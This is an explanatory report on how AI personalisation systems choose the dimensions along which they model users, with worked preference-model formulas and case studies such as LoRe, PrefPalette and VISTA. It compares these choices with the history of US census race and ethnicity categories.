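# Who decides the dimensions along which AI systems model their users

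## What a user model is and what its dimensions do

An AI system that adapts to its users needs a user model, which is whatever the system stores or infers about a person in order to predict or suit that person. The model covers only some of the ways people differ, such as their taste for short answers or their attachment to tradition, and some person or procedure chose which ones. That choice limits all later adaptation, because the system can adapt only to differences that the model covers.

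Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant whether to accept a job abroad while her father is ill. She judges advice about family by whether it honours duties to relatives. The assistant drafts two answers. One recommends hiring a carer and taking the job. The other begins with what she and her brothers owe their father, and then discusses the job. She picks the second because it honours those duties, but the assistant scores answers only on helpfulness, honesty, directness and conciseness, so its scores leave out her reason.

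If the two drafts score the same on all four dimensions, the user model records nothing about her choice, which is erasure. More likely, the second draft is longer and less direct, so the system attributes her choice to those scores and records that she likes long, roundabout answers. This is distortion, because the model has recorded her value as a different preference. Her next question, about a tax form, gets a longer answer. So does her next question about her family, but that answer contains no more about kin.

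The woman is an invented example, but scores of this kind are common. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) mentions that earlier developers scored an answer's helpfulness, harmlessness and factuality separately and then added up the scores.

### User models, memory and value profiles

A system can hold many facts about people without having a model of them. Wahlster's 1988 article *Distinguishing User Models from Discourse Models* gives the example of a staff database that returns "40" when a Mr Jones asks for his bonus. The reply uses information about the user, but Wahlster would not say that it uses a user model. He reserved the term for a store of explicit assumptions about every aspect of the user that could matter to the system's side of the conversation.

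Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, make a similar distinction for assistants built on large language models, the text-generating networks behind today's chatbots. They count information about a person as part of the user model when the system uses it in a decision, whatever its format. It may be a selection of past records, a readable profile, a table of attributes or an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a neural network computes. Memory only stores information. If an assistant kept the woman's remarks about her father for a year without retrieving them, they would not be part of her user model during that time.

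Wahlster's definition doesn't specify who decides which aspects of a user could matter. In the earliest systems, the programmer decided. Purificato, Boratto and De Luca (2024), in *User Modeling and User Profiling*, trace the term to the late 1970s and describe Grundy, a program that Elaine Rich reported in 1979. Grundy acted as a librarian, assigning people to stereotypes and suggesting novels to match. It could adjust the stereotypes as it dealt with more readers, but it started from an explicit account of which personality traits influence a taste in books, according to the *Preface* to a 1988 journal issue on user modelling.

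Current systems describe people in two main ways, according to Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*. Some build a persona out of fairly stable traits and stated preferences. Others work from a person's choices among candidate answers. A preference model is of the latter kind: it predicts which of two options a person will choose, usually by giving each option a score. A dimension, in either approach, is one respect in which the user model lets people or answers differ, and the taxonomy is the whole set of dimensions or categories that the system can use. (Some of the literature calls dimensions "attributes" or "features".)

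A value profile describes what one person cares about, either as numbers on dimensions or as text. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) uses text. A language model reads some of the judgments made by a rater, a person whose choices or scores supply training data, and writes a short description of the values behind them. Using text doesn't fully remove the taxonomy. A sentence can mention duties to kin as easily as brevity, but the language model still chooses what to mention and can work only from the judgments it is given. On four large datasets, the best of these profiles kept more than 70 percent of the usable predictive information in the ratings they summarised. That is a good result for a few lines of prose, but an average doesn't show whose values were lost.

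### The formula

Most preference models rest on a formula that Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised in 1952. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, give its usual form. Each option has a utility u, and the probability that a person chooses a over b depends only on the difference between the two utilities:

P(a over b) = σ(u(a) − u(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

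σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A difference of zero gives 0.5, and large positive differences give probabilities close to 1. Adding ten points to both utilities doesn't change the probability, because the difference between them stays the same.

To fit the formula to individuals, developers commonly split utility into two parts. One is φ(a), the list of scores that answer a receives on the dimensions. The other is w, the list of weights that one person puts on them. Multiplying each score by its weight and adding up gives the utility, so that

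P(a over b) = σ(w · (φ(a) − φ(b)))

Suppose there are two dimensions, directness and conciseness, and a user whose weights are (1, −0.5). She likes directness and dislikes conciseness half as strongly. Answer a scores one point higher than b on both, so the feature difference is (1, 1). The utility difference is 1 × 1 + (−0.5) × 1 = 0.5, so the model predicts that she will choose a with probability σ(0.5), or about 0.62. For a second user with weights (1, −2), the utility difference is −1 and the probability falls to about 0.27.

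These two users differ only in their weights. The scores φ belong to the answers and are the same for everyone. A "helpfulness" dimension may therefore not cover the kin-duty user's concern, even though she may think that advice that neglects her father does not help her. If the helpfulness score reflects what most raters find helpful, and most find the job-first draft more helpful, then that draft scores higher for her too. Her choice of the other draft can only lower her weight on helpfulness in general, which is not what she meant.

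The mathematical form also limits which preferences a model can represent. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026), which gives conciseness and formality as sample dimensions, requires each user's weights to be non-negative and sum to one. This rules out the −0.5 in the worked example. If a user dislikes brevity, the lowest weight it can have is zero, so the model can represent the dislike only if another dimension rewards length. The formula also requires a consistent ranking, so it cannot represent someone who prefers a to b, b to c and c to a. Because it adds the weighted dimensions together, enough convenience can always outweigh a neglected duty. The kin-duty user may reject that trade however much convenience she gains. A designer could come closer to her view by adding a dimension for whether an answer breaches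 a duty to kin and giving it a very large weight.

Still, there are good reasons to keep the list short and shared. A separate preference model for each person would typically need thousands of that person's judgments. Shenfeld and colleagues first learn a set of scoring functions from many users' choices, then hold the functions fixed and ask each new user to choose the better answer in each of 10 to 20 pairs, which is enough to estimate how much weight each function should get for that user. In their test with real users, people preferred the personalised answers to GPT-4o's default ones 67 percent of the time. However, a new user's choices cannot add a function to the set.

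### Dimension, weight and aggregation rule

A dimension is something that can vary, and a weight is how much one person cares about it. When a single system serves many people, it also needs an aggregation rule, which combines their weights or choices into one. Arguments about whose preferences AI systems should follow are usually about weights and aggregation rules. This report is about the dimensions, which have to be chosen first.

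The aggregation rule alone can change the outcome. Suppose three people compare the same two answers, with the feature difference of (1, 1). Two of them have weights (1, −0.5), so each prefers a by 0.5. The third has weights (−1, −1) and prefers b by 2. A majority vote selects a. Averaging the weights gives (1/3, −2/3), a utility difference of −1/3, so b wins. People seriously dispute which rule is fairer, but both sides can argue their case without mentioning that the answers differ in anything besides directness and conciseness.

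*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) applied voting theory to the problem of combining conflicting feedback, and shows that three voting rules can rank the same three options in three different orders. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys the work that followed. Developers usually train assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which they pool raters' choices, fit one scoring function to the pool, and adjust the assistant to score well. Halpern and colleagues explain that, under idealised conditions, this method applies a voting rule called the Borda count, even if the developers never thought about voting. The fitted function ranks answers by how often raters prefer them to a randomly drawn alternative, which favours broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones.

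Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, separate the three elements in their notation: a fixed map from answers to features, a list of weights for each person, and a rule for combining people. They then derive rules with attractive properties, such as a guarantee that nobody falls below a chosen level of welfare. They acknowledge that such choices concentrate power in whoever makes them, but the powers they list all concern aggregation: how much each person counts, where the welfare floor lies, and how much harm one participant may cause another. They discuss the feature map under limitations, where they note that the guarantees hold only approximately if the features omit aspects of what people want. One of their demonstrations uses 15 dimensions, and they do not claim that 15 are enough.

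The choice of features can make an aggregation rule fail even its least controversial requirement, that an answer everyone prefers should score higher. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem that a model which holds the features fixed and fits only the weights can score one answer higher even when every rater prefers the other. This happens because a single set of weights must fit all the comparisons. The failure disappears if each answer has its own freely fitted score instead of one computed from features. The theorem does not show how often the failure occurs in practice, and many developers train the features along with the weights. Still, nobody can vouch for an aggregation rule without examining the features it relies on.

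*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) separates the question of whose preferences count from the question of how a system represents them. It notes that when a system combines several specialised components, no later reweighting can restore a perspective that none of them contains. Reweighting cannot restore a missing dimension either. A weight of zero on duties to kin may misdescribe the woman, but more evidence can correct it. If the model has no such dimension, there is no entry to correct, and giving her ten votes would only amplify her recorded views on directness.

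This affects who counts as a minority. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) classes someone as a minority user when the majority's choice matches theirs less than half the time. The kin-duty user could easily fall outside this definition, because she may agree with most people about recipes, spreadsheets and travel plans and disagree with them only about family. She still has a minority value profile, meaning one that few people in the data share, whether or not she belongs to a demographic minority.

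### Reliability and construct validity

Judging a dimension requires two ideas from measurement theory. Reliability is how consistently different observers, or repeated measurements, give the same result. Construct validity is how well a measure captures the thing it is named after. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces this second idea to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl.

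*Measurement and Fairness* (2019) introduces measurement with the examples of height and socioeconomic status. If two nurses measure the same man and both get 178 centimetres, the measurement is reliable. Socioeconomic status is harder to measure because researchers can't observe it directly and must use something they can observe, such as income. Payslips and tax records will agree closely, so the income figure is reliable. But it has poor construct validity as a measure of socioeconomic status, because a retired couple with a small pension and a large house, fully paid for, will count as poor.

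*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) links reliability and validity to two kinds of error. Random error scatters results and lowers reliability. Systematic error pushes results the same way each time and lowers validity. Repeating the measurement doesn't expose systematic error, and neither does agreement between observers, since people who label data can consistently agree on the wrong thing (*The signal is the ceiling*, 2026).

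Preference data have trouble with both. People do not always repeat their own choices, especially when they have no strong view or the two answers hardly differ. Dong and colleagues compare this to test-retest reliability in the behavioural sciences and doubt that human consistency exceeds 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The kin-duty user presents the opposite problem, because she is very consistent on family questions. Month after month she picks the longer, less direct answer, and each choice strengthens the entry "dislikes directness". The entry may even predict her next choice rather well, as long as answers that take kin seriously also tend to be longer.

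Developers usually test a dimension by how well it predicts, but that can't establish what the dimension measures. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a component can predict people's comparisons well without corresponding to any stable value, and that researchers should check its label with people instead of inferring it from the numbers. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* also lists content validity, the requirement that a measure cover all the relevant aspects of its subject. The four scores don't meet that requirement for this woman, no matter how accurately the system computes them.

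## Where AI developers get the dimensions

The four scores in the woman's case are typical of the lists developers write themselves. Developers can also borrow dimensions from social science, fit them to people's choices, or have a language model propose them. Many systems mix these methods, for instance by borrowing a questionnaire and then learning the dimensions from the answers, so it helps to go through a few systems step by step and see who, or what, made each decision.

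### Lists written by hand

NVIDIA's researchers chose the five scales used in the company's HelpSteer dataset (2023). Raters scored each answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and had no place to record anything else they cared about.

More recent systems still use lists of this kind but have language models do the scoring. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) aims to prevent a side effect of repeated training. When an assistant keeps generating answers and learning from judgments of them, it drifts towards whatever feature those judgments favour most often. To measure the drift, the paper uses a list of features that follows a scheme from a 2024 paper by Lee and colleagues. The scheme has five domains (style, tone, harmlessness, background knowledge and informativeness) with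 five sub-features each. Those under style are clarity, conciseness, format, vividness and consistency.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, reads a question with the chosen and rejected answers and infers which sub-feature in each domain probably led to the choice. Classifiers then learn to predict these sub-features from the question alone. The researchers adjust the predictions so that each sub-feature is as common among new questions as in the original data. Finally, a language model turns the predicted sub-features into instructions for the assistant.

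GPT-4o has to assign exactly one sub-feature in every domain, and the scheme has no "other" category for whatever the list does not name. If GPT-4o were asked why the woman picked the draft about her father, it would have to give something like vividness as the stylistic reason. The later steps would then preserve the share of choices that people supposedly made for vividness. No one asks the people who made the choices for their reasons.

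Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025) chose 19 attributes for *PrefPalette*. Nine concern style and manners: formality, verbosity, directness, assertiveness, supportiveness, politeness, sarcasm, humour and empathy. The other ten are the basic values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including tradition, benevolence and security. The researchers used Meta's large language model Llama 3 405B to rewrite Reddit comments so that they expressed more or less of one attribute but kept the same content. They then trained a small model for each attribute to tell the versions apart. A preference model uses all 19 small models to predict which of two comments won more net votes in a given Reddit community, and learns how much each attribute matters there.

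PrefPalette predicted votes 46.6 percent better than GPT-4o on average across 45 communities, and its weights make sense. For example, they show that r/AskHistorians rewards verbosity and r/MaliciousCompliance rewards sarcasm. But the weights describe communities, not individuals, so a historian who likes short answers is still treated as preferring long ones. Llama also affects what the attributes mean. The researchers supply the word "tradition", but the small model learns its meaning from what Llama changes when it makes a comment more traditional, which may differ from what Schwartz meant. Li and colleagues checked the weights with people and found that highly weighted attributes were associated with what a community liked. This supports the weights on the 19 attributes, but the check could not have shown whether an important attribute was missing.

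Researchers also use hand-written lists to test systems that learn their dimensions. Shenfeld and colleagues learned their scoring functions from choices, but in one test they had language models play users built from seven pairs of traits. Such a test can show that a method recovers the traits the researchers wrote down, but it gives little evidence about whether the method would find a concern that hadn't occurred to them.

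### Lists and questions from social science

A borrowed list has some support from outside AI. Schwartz, for example, had tested his theory of values in 20 countries by 1992. Developers still decide which theories to borrow and how to combine them. Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *VISPA*, assembled 31 values:

- Schwartz's ten basic values
- six dimensions for comparing cultures, such as individualism and power distance
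- seven moral theories, including utilitarianism, Confucianism and Ubuntu
- four items from AI safety: fairness, truthfulness, toxicity and harmfulness
- four values that they label "non-WEIRD": face, karma, honour and spirituality

WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. The list oddly counts toxicity as a value, but it is much broader than most.

For each of VISPA's 31 values, a language model writes pairs of texts about the same scenario, one expressing the value and the other avoiding or opposing it. The researchers compare how a model represents the two texts internally to find a direction in which they can push its activations, the numbers it computes as it works. For each question, another model scores how relevant each value is and keeps the top six. VISPA then writes a comment for each of the six, pushing the activations in the matching direction,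 and a main model builds the final answer from the comments.

VISPA chooses values to suit the question, not the person, so it has no user model in the sense used here. The woman and her least dutiful brother would get the same six values for the same question. A value can also be on the list of 31 and rarely be chosen. In tests where the system had to match how a population's answers are distributed, commonsense morality made the top six for 76 percent of questions and tradition for 0.3 percent. In tests that called for a range of perspectives, the figures were 53 and 11 percent. Perhaps few of the questions touched on tradition, but a general-purpose relevance model determined which ones did, and the list alone doesn't show how rarely it selected tradition.

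In *VISTA*, Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026) took their questions from the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire, and learned the dimensions from the answers. They used 5,652 respondents from the United States and the United Kingdom, who had each answered about 130 of 226 items on subjects such as religion, immigration and trust. They turned nearly every item into two opposed statements, such as "religion is important in my life" and its denial. They split longer scales at the midpoint, so mild and strong agreement became the same answer.

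In VISTA, a neural network learned to compress each person's answers into 32 numbers that help predict the person's other answers. A second network uses those numbers to change a language model's activations so that the model answers more like that person. VISTA also picks which question to ask next. On the World Values Survey, it stopped after about 8 of 131 questions and achieved 94 percent of the improvement it would have gained from a person's full set of answers.

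The survey's designers chose the questions, and the answers of Americans and Britons shaped the dimensions. Xu and colleagues tried 16, 32 and 64 dimensions and kept 32, the only number at which every trial run converged. Convergence is a sensible engineering reason for the choice, but it has nothing to do with how many values people hold.

The researchers named the dimensions last. They examined the main direction in which VISTA pushes the language model, saw which survey answers went with it, and called it religious traditionalism. The axis is meaningful, since the positions that the adjusted model gave new respondents correlated at 0.73 with their actual positions. When the researchers applied the same compression network to a different survey and retrained the second network, the main direction became safety versus danger.

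### Dimensions learned from choices

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) argues against choosing dimensions in advance, because sorting people by demographic group, personality trait or writing style can miss differences within each group. People also find it hard to put their preferences into words. *LoRe* therefore derives the dimensions from people's choices.

The formula is the one from the previous section, now with K dimensions and a subscript for the user:

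P_i(a over b) = σ(w_i · (φ(a) − φ(b))), where φ(a) = (φ_1(a), …, φ_K(a))

As before, users differ only in their weights w_i. The shared scoring functions φ, together called the basis, now come from fitting the data. In LoRe's experiments, an existing scoring model first turns each answer into 4,096 numbers, and each φ_k is a weighted sum of those numbers. Each φ_k is a latent dimension, meaning that it is found by fitting data and has no name until someone gives it one. The fitting procedure adjusts the sums and all the users' weights together to make the observed choices as probable as possible. New users get only weights of their own, as in the system of Shenfeld and colleagues. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the same design at about the same time in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025).

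Developers have to choose K, the number of dimensions the model learns. Barreto and colleagues explain that if K is too small, the model can't capture the preferences in the data. If it is too large, the model may in effect become a separate model for each rater, with little that carries over to new people. Developers also can't infer how many criteria people use from a K that works well. In one experiment, the researchers simulated raters who each liked or disliked 13 hand-made features, such as an answer's length or its number of adverbs. The system handled varied tastes best with 32 or more learned dimensions, although the raters' choices were based on only 13 features.

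The right number of dimensions, K, also depends on whether developers allow negative weights. LoRe doesn't, so it needs a separate dimension for each of two opposite tastes. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) allow them in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. On simulated users, their method predicted 89.0 percent of new choices with one dimension, while LoRe needed two to reach 88.8 percent.

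Even with K settled, users' choices may not determine what each dimension is. The earlier user had weights of (1, −0.5) on directness and conciseness. Her preferences can also be described using the sum and difference of those two dimensions, with weights of (0.25, 0.75). An answer that scores one point higher on both old dimensions scores (2, 0) higher on the new ones. The utility difference is 0.5 either way, since 1 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0. A similar conversion works for every user and every pair of answers, so no amount of choice data could distinguish the two versions. Yet anyone naming the dimensions would call the old pair "directness" and "conciseness", and might call their sum "brusqueness".

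Shenfeld et al. and Eldagla et al. both point out this ambiguity. LoRe's restriction on weights reduces it. Eldagla et al. handle it by interpreting only quantities that the conversion doesn't change. They split each person's weights into a shared part and a personal deviation, w_i = w̄ + δ_i, and study the resulting overall direction of taste without trying to name the separate dimensions.

To name that direction, the team had a language model write pairs of answers that differed in one concept, such as confidence or formatting, and measured how closely the learned direction matched the difference. They then gave identical prompts to a second language model and compared the two models' versions of six concepts, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The average was 0.67. Creativity scored 0.95, but repetition scored −0.25, so the two versions pointed in partly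 opposite directions, even though both sets of examples looked correct. Each model was consistent with itself, scoring 0.85 or above. In measurement theory terms, the labels were reliable but their construct validity was doubtful. Whoever picks the labelling model therefore has some influence over what a dimension is called, and a method that describes a user's weights in words could have the same weakness.

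The personal weights may also add little. Eldagla and colleagues applied their method to two datasets of real people's choices, PRISM and Community Alignment. On Community Alignment, deleting every personal deviation changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and on PRISM they found no reliable benefit either. The method detected differences that the researchers planted in the PRISM data, but it could have missed weaker or differently encoded ones.

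They also found a fault in LoRe's released code. It left stray brackets and quotation marks around the rejected answers, so a model could spot them without learning anything about preferences. After they fixed this, accuracy fell from about 98 to about 59 percent. The LoRe team told them that the fault had affected the published results, so those results can't show that the approach works. Shenfeld and colleagues' test with real users is separate evidence, but it used GPT-4o's default answers as the comparison, so some of the gain may come from tastes that most users share.

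### Lists proposed by a language model

Latent dimensions come without names, and hiring an expert to write a list is slow and costly. In *FaST*, Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues (2025) have GPT-4o write the list instead. They give it a questionnaire of fewer than 100 questions, each with several possible answers, and ask for 20 features that describe how the answers differ. GPT-4o describes each feature and both ends of its scale. It isn't given any user's choices at this stage, so the list is the same for every user.

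A smaller language model then scores every answer from 1 to 5 on each feature. The user picks one answer per question, and the system finds the 20 weights that best explain the picks. Since there are more than two answers to choose from, it uses an extended form of the formula. If answer k has utility u_k = w · φ(k), the probability of picking it from n answers is

P(k) = e^(u_k) / (e^(u_1) + … + e^(u_n))

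With two answers this reduces to the formula for pairs.

For both questionnaires, the questions largely determined the dimensions. One questionnaire consists of 100 requests for explanations, such as "What is civil engineering?", which the researchers selected from an existing dataset. GPT-4o's list for it includes humorous tone, technical jargon and philosophical depth, but also biological focus, mechanical focus and evolutionary perspective. The last three presumably reflect the topics of the questions. The other questionnaire describes situations in a fantasy game, and its list includes stealth, combat preparedness and mystical awareness.

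On the explanation questionnaire, the system picked the user's preferred answer 75 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. However, GPT-4o had also written the candidate answers and simulated the users, following eight profiles that the researchers built from the earlier dimensions of expertise, informativeness and style. The result shows that GPT-4o's features can describe its own choices among answers it wrote. Thonet and colleagues acknowledge that such simple profiles may miss the variety of real preferences, and suggest a study with human participants.

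Grog, a simulated user in the fantasy game, is a violent half-orc who seldom liked any of the three actions on offer, probably because GPT-4o tends to write more civil behaviour. An automated judge gave the actions picked for him 2.87 out of 5 for fit, against an average of 3.46 across all characters. After the system learned from his least bad options which named features he favoured, it generated new actions that scored 3.30. This is an advantage over copying his past choices. But GPT-4o's list of 20 features happened to include "direct action", and a user whose main concern is missing from the list can't benefit in the same way.

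### Memories in free text

Many deployed assistants store sentences about their users, much like the value profiles of Sorensen and colleagues. In both, a sentence can mention duties to relatives, but only if the language model includes them.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users. ChatGPT had created 96 percent of them without being asked, and 52 percent contained psychological information about the user. The researchers could trace 84 percent to something the user had said.

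The last figure is fairly reassuring about what ChatGPT saved, but it doesn't measure what ChatGPT left out. If the woman mentions her father's illness, her brothers, a tax form and her dislike of long emails, and ChatGPT saves only the remarks about the form and the emails, every entry is accurate but her user model contains nothing about her family. Eighty users are also too few to show how often this happens to people with unusual values.

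In April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations in addition to her saved memories, including remarks it had never saved. This may recover some of what the saved memories omit. It also means that a user who reads her saved memories sees only part of what ChatGPT may use about her.

### Whether learned dimensions have a designer

Developers still influence the dimensions that come from data or free text, because they decide whose data to use, which questions those people answer, and which answers they can choose from. They don't have to specify the dimensions themselves. Nobody at Meta wrote a list of dimensions for LoRe, and fitting a model to data can reveal a difference between people that no developer foresaw, which a hand-written list can't do.

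The choice of raters matters most. In one of LoRe's experiments, 20 workers who compared summaries of Reddit posts supplied all the choices behind the shared dimensions. Barreto and colleagues worked out how the size of the rater pool affects a model. Suppose m raters make n choices each. With many raters, the gap between a model's error on the collected data and its error on the whole population is, with high probability, at most about

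√(2g(W/n + B)/m)

Here W is how much the error varies from choice to choice for a typical person, B is how much the average error varies between people, and g depends only on how much certainty the developer wants. More choices from the same raters shrink W/n, but only more raters can reduce the effect of B. Suppose a developer collects 10,000 choices and W equals B. With 100 raters making 100 choices each, the limit is about seven times larger than with 10,000 raters making one choice each. The result also assumes that the raters are a random sample of the eventual users, so it offers no assurance to people who care about duties to kin if they never join the pool.

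The questions and candidate answers affect which dimensions the fitting procedure creates, because in the formula a dimension affects a choice only through the difference φ_k(a) − φ_k(b). If nobody asks about family, or both answers treat the father the same way, that difference is zero for duties to kin. The choices then contain no information about that dimension and give the fitting procedure no basis for creating it.

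Developers also choose what the dimensions are built from. LoRe's dimensions are combinations of 4,096 numbers from a scoring model that someone else had trained, so they can't represent differences that those numbers don't capture. Barreto and colleagues tested a related shortcut. They learned features from pooled choices without distinguishing between raters, and only then gave each user personal weights. This predicted new users' choices no better than a model with no personalisation. The number of dimensions, K, also matters. The fitting procedure is designed to explain as many choices as possible, so when K is small, the dimensions tend to reflect differences that show up often, such as length. A concern that few people have, and only on some questions, is likely to be left out.

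Developers who use learned dimensions make weaker decisions than those who write a list. Setting K to 32 doesn't determine what the 32 dimensions will be, and recruiting 20 raters isn't a decision to leave out duties to kin. This also makes the omission harder to notice. Someone who writes a list by hand can read it and see that family is missing. A developer with 32 unnamed dimensions would first have to suspect that something was missing, then find people who care about it and questions whose answers depend on it.

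## How census categories were chosen and changed

Governments were sorting people into categories long before AI developers were, and their lists are easier to study because they appear on public forms. The United States has taken a census every ten years since 1790 and has recorded race in some form each time, but the categories have changed repeatedly. Their history turns on four choices that face anyone who designs a taxonomy of people:

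- who assigns the category, an official or the person described
- whether a person may have several categories or only one
- what falls into the residual category, the "other" box for whatever the taxonomy doesn't name
- whether to ask about the subject at all

Kim and colleagues made all four when they had GPT-4o pick one feature per domain from a fixed list with no "other" box.

### From enumerators to self-identification

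For most of American history, census enumerators went door to door and decided each person's race, usually by looking. The distinctions were finest in 1890, when enumerators had to write "black" for anyone with at least three-quarters "black blood", "mulatto" for three-eighths to five-eighths, "quadroon" for one-quarter, and "octoroon" for one-eighth or any trace. These categories worked only for ancestry counted in eighths, so someone with eleven Black great-great-grandparents out of sixteen fell between "mulatto" and "black". Enumerators also had no way to find out such fractions.

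In *Shades of Citizenship* (2000), the political scientist Melissa Nobles links Congress's order for the count to politicians and scientists who wanted to test a racial theory of the time, that people of mixed ancestry were weaker and would die out. Enumerators reported 956,989 mulattoes, 105,135 quadroons and 69,936 octoroons, but the Census Office itself warned that the figures were of little value. It dropped all three terms in 1900. "Mulatto" returned in 1910 and 1920, but from 1930 enumerators had to record anyone with both Black and white ancestry as "Negro", however small the Black share.

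The Census Bureau first adopted self-identification largely for methodological reasons. Its statisticians had learned from an experiment during the 1950 census that enumerators influenced the answers they collected, each in a different way. Forms that people filled in themselves removed much of that error and cost less. Many households completed their own forms in 1960, and by 1970 most did. Meanwhile, the civil rights laws of 1964 and 1965 created a demand for more accurate counts.

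The change to self-identification affected the results. The number of American Indians counted more than tripled between 1960 and 1990, which births alone can't explain. The sociologist Joane Nagel attributed much of the growth to people who had begun to call themselves Indian. Self-identification also changed what the census measured. It records how people see themselves, whereas someone studying discrimination by landlords may need to know how landlords see them.

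### Directive 15 and the "Hispanic" category

To enforce the civil rights laws, federal agencies had to find out whether schools, employers and lenders treated groups differently. Each agency used its own categories, so their records were hard to combine. In the mid-1970s a committee of federal education officials drafted a common list. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that sets statistical policy, issued it in 1977 as the standard now called Directive 15.

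The Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026) lists the original categories as four races (American Indian or Alaskan Native, Asian or Pacific Islander, Black, and White) and two ethnicities (Hispanic and not Hispanic). A person of mixed descent was assigned the single category that best matched "the individual's recognition in his community". Most people now filled in their own census forms, but this rule was still based on how others saw them. OMB made self-identification the preferred method only in 1997, and still allowed officials to judge by observation where that was more practical.

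Before it had a Hispanic category, the census listed "Mexican" as a race in 1930. Mexico's government and the League of United Latin American Citizens objected, since the law barred most immigrants who were not white from becoming citizens. Franklin Roosevelt's administration went back to classifying Mexican Americans as white, and the category was gone by 1940.

By the late 1960s many Hispanic activists wanted their communities to be counted separately. Civil rights programmes depended on statistics, and a group counted only as white couldn't show that it was poorer or worse housed. The sociologist G. Cristina Mora describes their campaign in *Making Hispanics* (2014). Under pressure from the White House, the Census Bureau added a question on Spanish origin to a 1970 census form sent to 5 percent of households. Many people in the central and southern United States apparently chose the option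 "Central or South American" by mistake. In 1976 Congress passed a law, sponsored by Representative Edward Roybal, that told agencies to collect data on Americans of Spanish origin. The Bureau consulted a committee of Hispanic advisers and asked everyone a separate question on Spanish origin in 1980.

Before the census grouped them together, Mexican Americans in the Southwest, Puerto Ricans in New York and Cubans in Miami had done little politically as one group. Mora argues that a national category benefited activists, who could claim to speak for millions; Bureau officials, who could answer complaints about undercounting; and Spanish-language broadcasters, who could sell advertisers a national audience. The category's vagueness helped, because nobody had to settle what its members had in common. Activists asked for the category, so officials did not simply impose it, but those activists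 were a small part of the population it describes.

### Multiple answers and the "other" box

In the 1990s groups such as the Association of MultiEthnic Americans and Project RACE, many of whose members were parents of mixed-race children, objected that the census made children choose between their parents' races. Project RACE wanted a "multiracial" box. Major civil rights organisations opposed it because each person who moved to the new box would lower the count for an existing minority. As a compromise, an interagency committee proposed letting people mark more than one race without adding a box. OMB adopted the proposal in 1997, and it took effect in the 2000 census. For civil rights enforcement, OMB then told agencies to count anyone who marked White and one minority race only as a member of that minority.

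How officials process the answers can matter as much as the categories on the form. *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* (Contreras, 2026) reports that the number of Americans with two or more races rose from 9 million in 2010 to 33.8 million in 2020. The Census Bureau attributes a substantial share of the increase to changes in the questions and in how answers were coded and processed. The shift was largest among Hispanic people. The health policy organisation KFF found that the share of Hispanic people recorded as multiracial rose from 4 to 44 percent between 2010 and 2021, while the share recorded as White fell from 64 to 16 percent.

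In 2020 the Bureau gave people who marked White or Black a line to write their origins on, then coded what they wrote. A man who ticked "White" and wrote "Mexican" could be coded as White plus "some other race", and therefore counted as multiracial. The sociologists Paul Starr and Christina Pao argued in 2024 that this procedure produced most of the multiracial boom. If they are right, the Bureau's coding distorted many answers, in the sense used earlier.

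The code list that links written answers to categories is also public. The Census Bureau (2024) asked for comments on a new version, and *Leadership Conference Comments on the Proposed Race/Ethnicity Code List* describes the review as a once-a-decade event. The Leadership Conference is a coalition of more than 240 civil rights organisations, so at least some people outside the government check how the Bureau sorts the answers.

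The census has had a residual category for race since 1910, though Directive 15 didn't include one. Since 2005 the Census Bureau has had to offer "some other race" on the census and on the American Community Survey, its large annual survey. The National Health Law Program's *Risks and Rewards of Demographic Data Collection* (2023) shows that Latino people's recorded races depend on whether a dataset has this option. Without it, many are recorded under one of the named races. In 2020 almost 50 million people were counted as "some other race", alone or in combination, more than were counted as Black. A residual category that large is good evidence that the named categories don't suit many of the people filling in the form.

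### The 2024 standard and its delays

Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026) explains that Hispanic people and people with roots in the Middle East or North Africa, in particular, kept choosing "some other race". The second group was officially White, and Arab American organisations had campaigned for decades for a separate category.

The Census Bureau began testing a single question for race and ethnicity in 2008 and found that more people answered it than answered two separate ones. An interagency group's proposals went out for comment in 2017, but the first Trump administration did not adopt them. A second group, formed in 2022, held listening sessions and published new proposals. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) made the final decision in March 2024. Its *Revisions to OMB's Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2024) requires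 agencies to use one combined question, add a "Middle Eastern or North African" category, and normally collect detailed origins as well.

According to KION's *The government wants to change how it collects race and ethnicity data*, advocates for Afro-Latinos feared that combining the race and ethnicity questions would make racial inequality harder to see. Someone both Black and Latino had previously answered two questions, but on a combined list might tick only "Hispanic or Latino", even though the form allows several answers.

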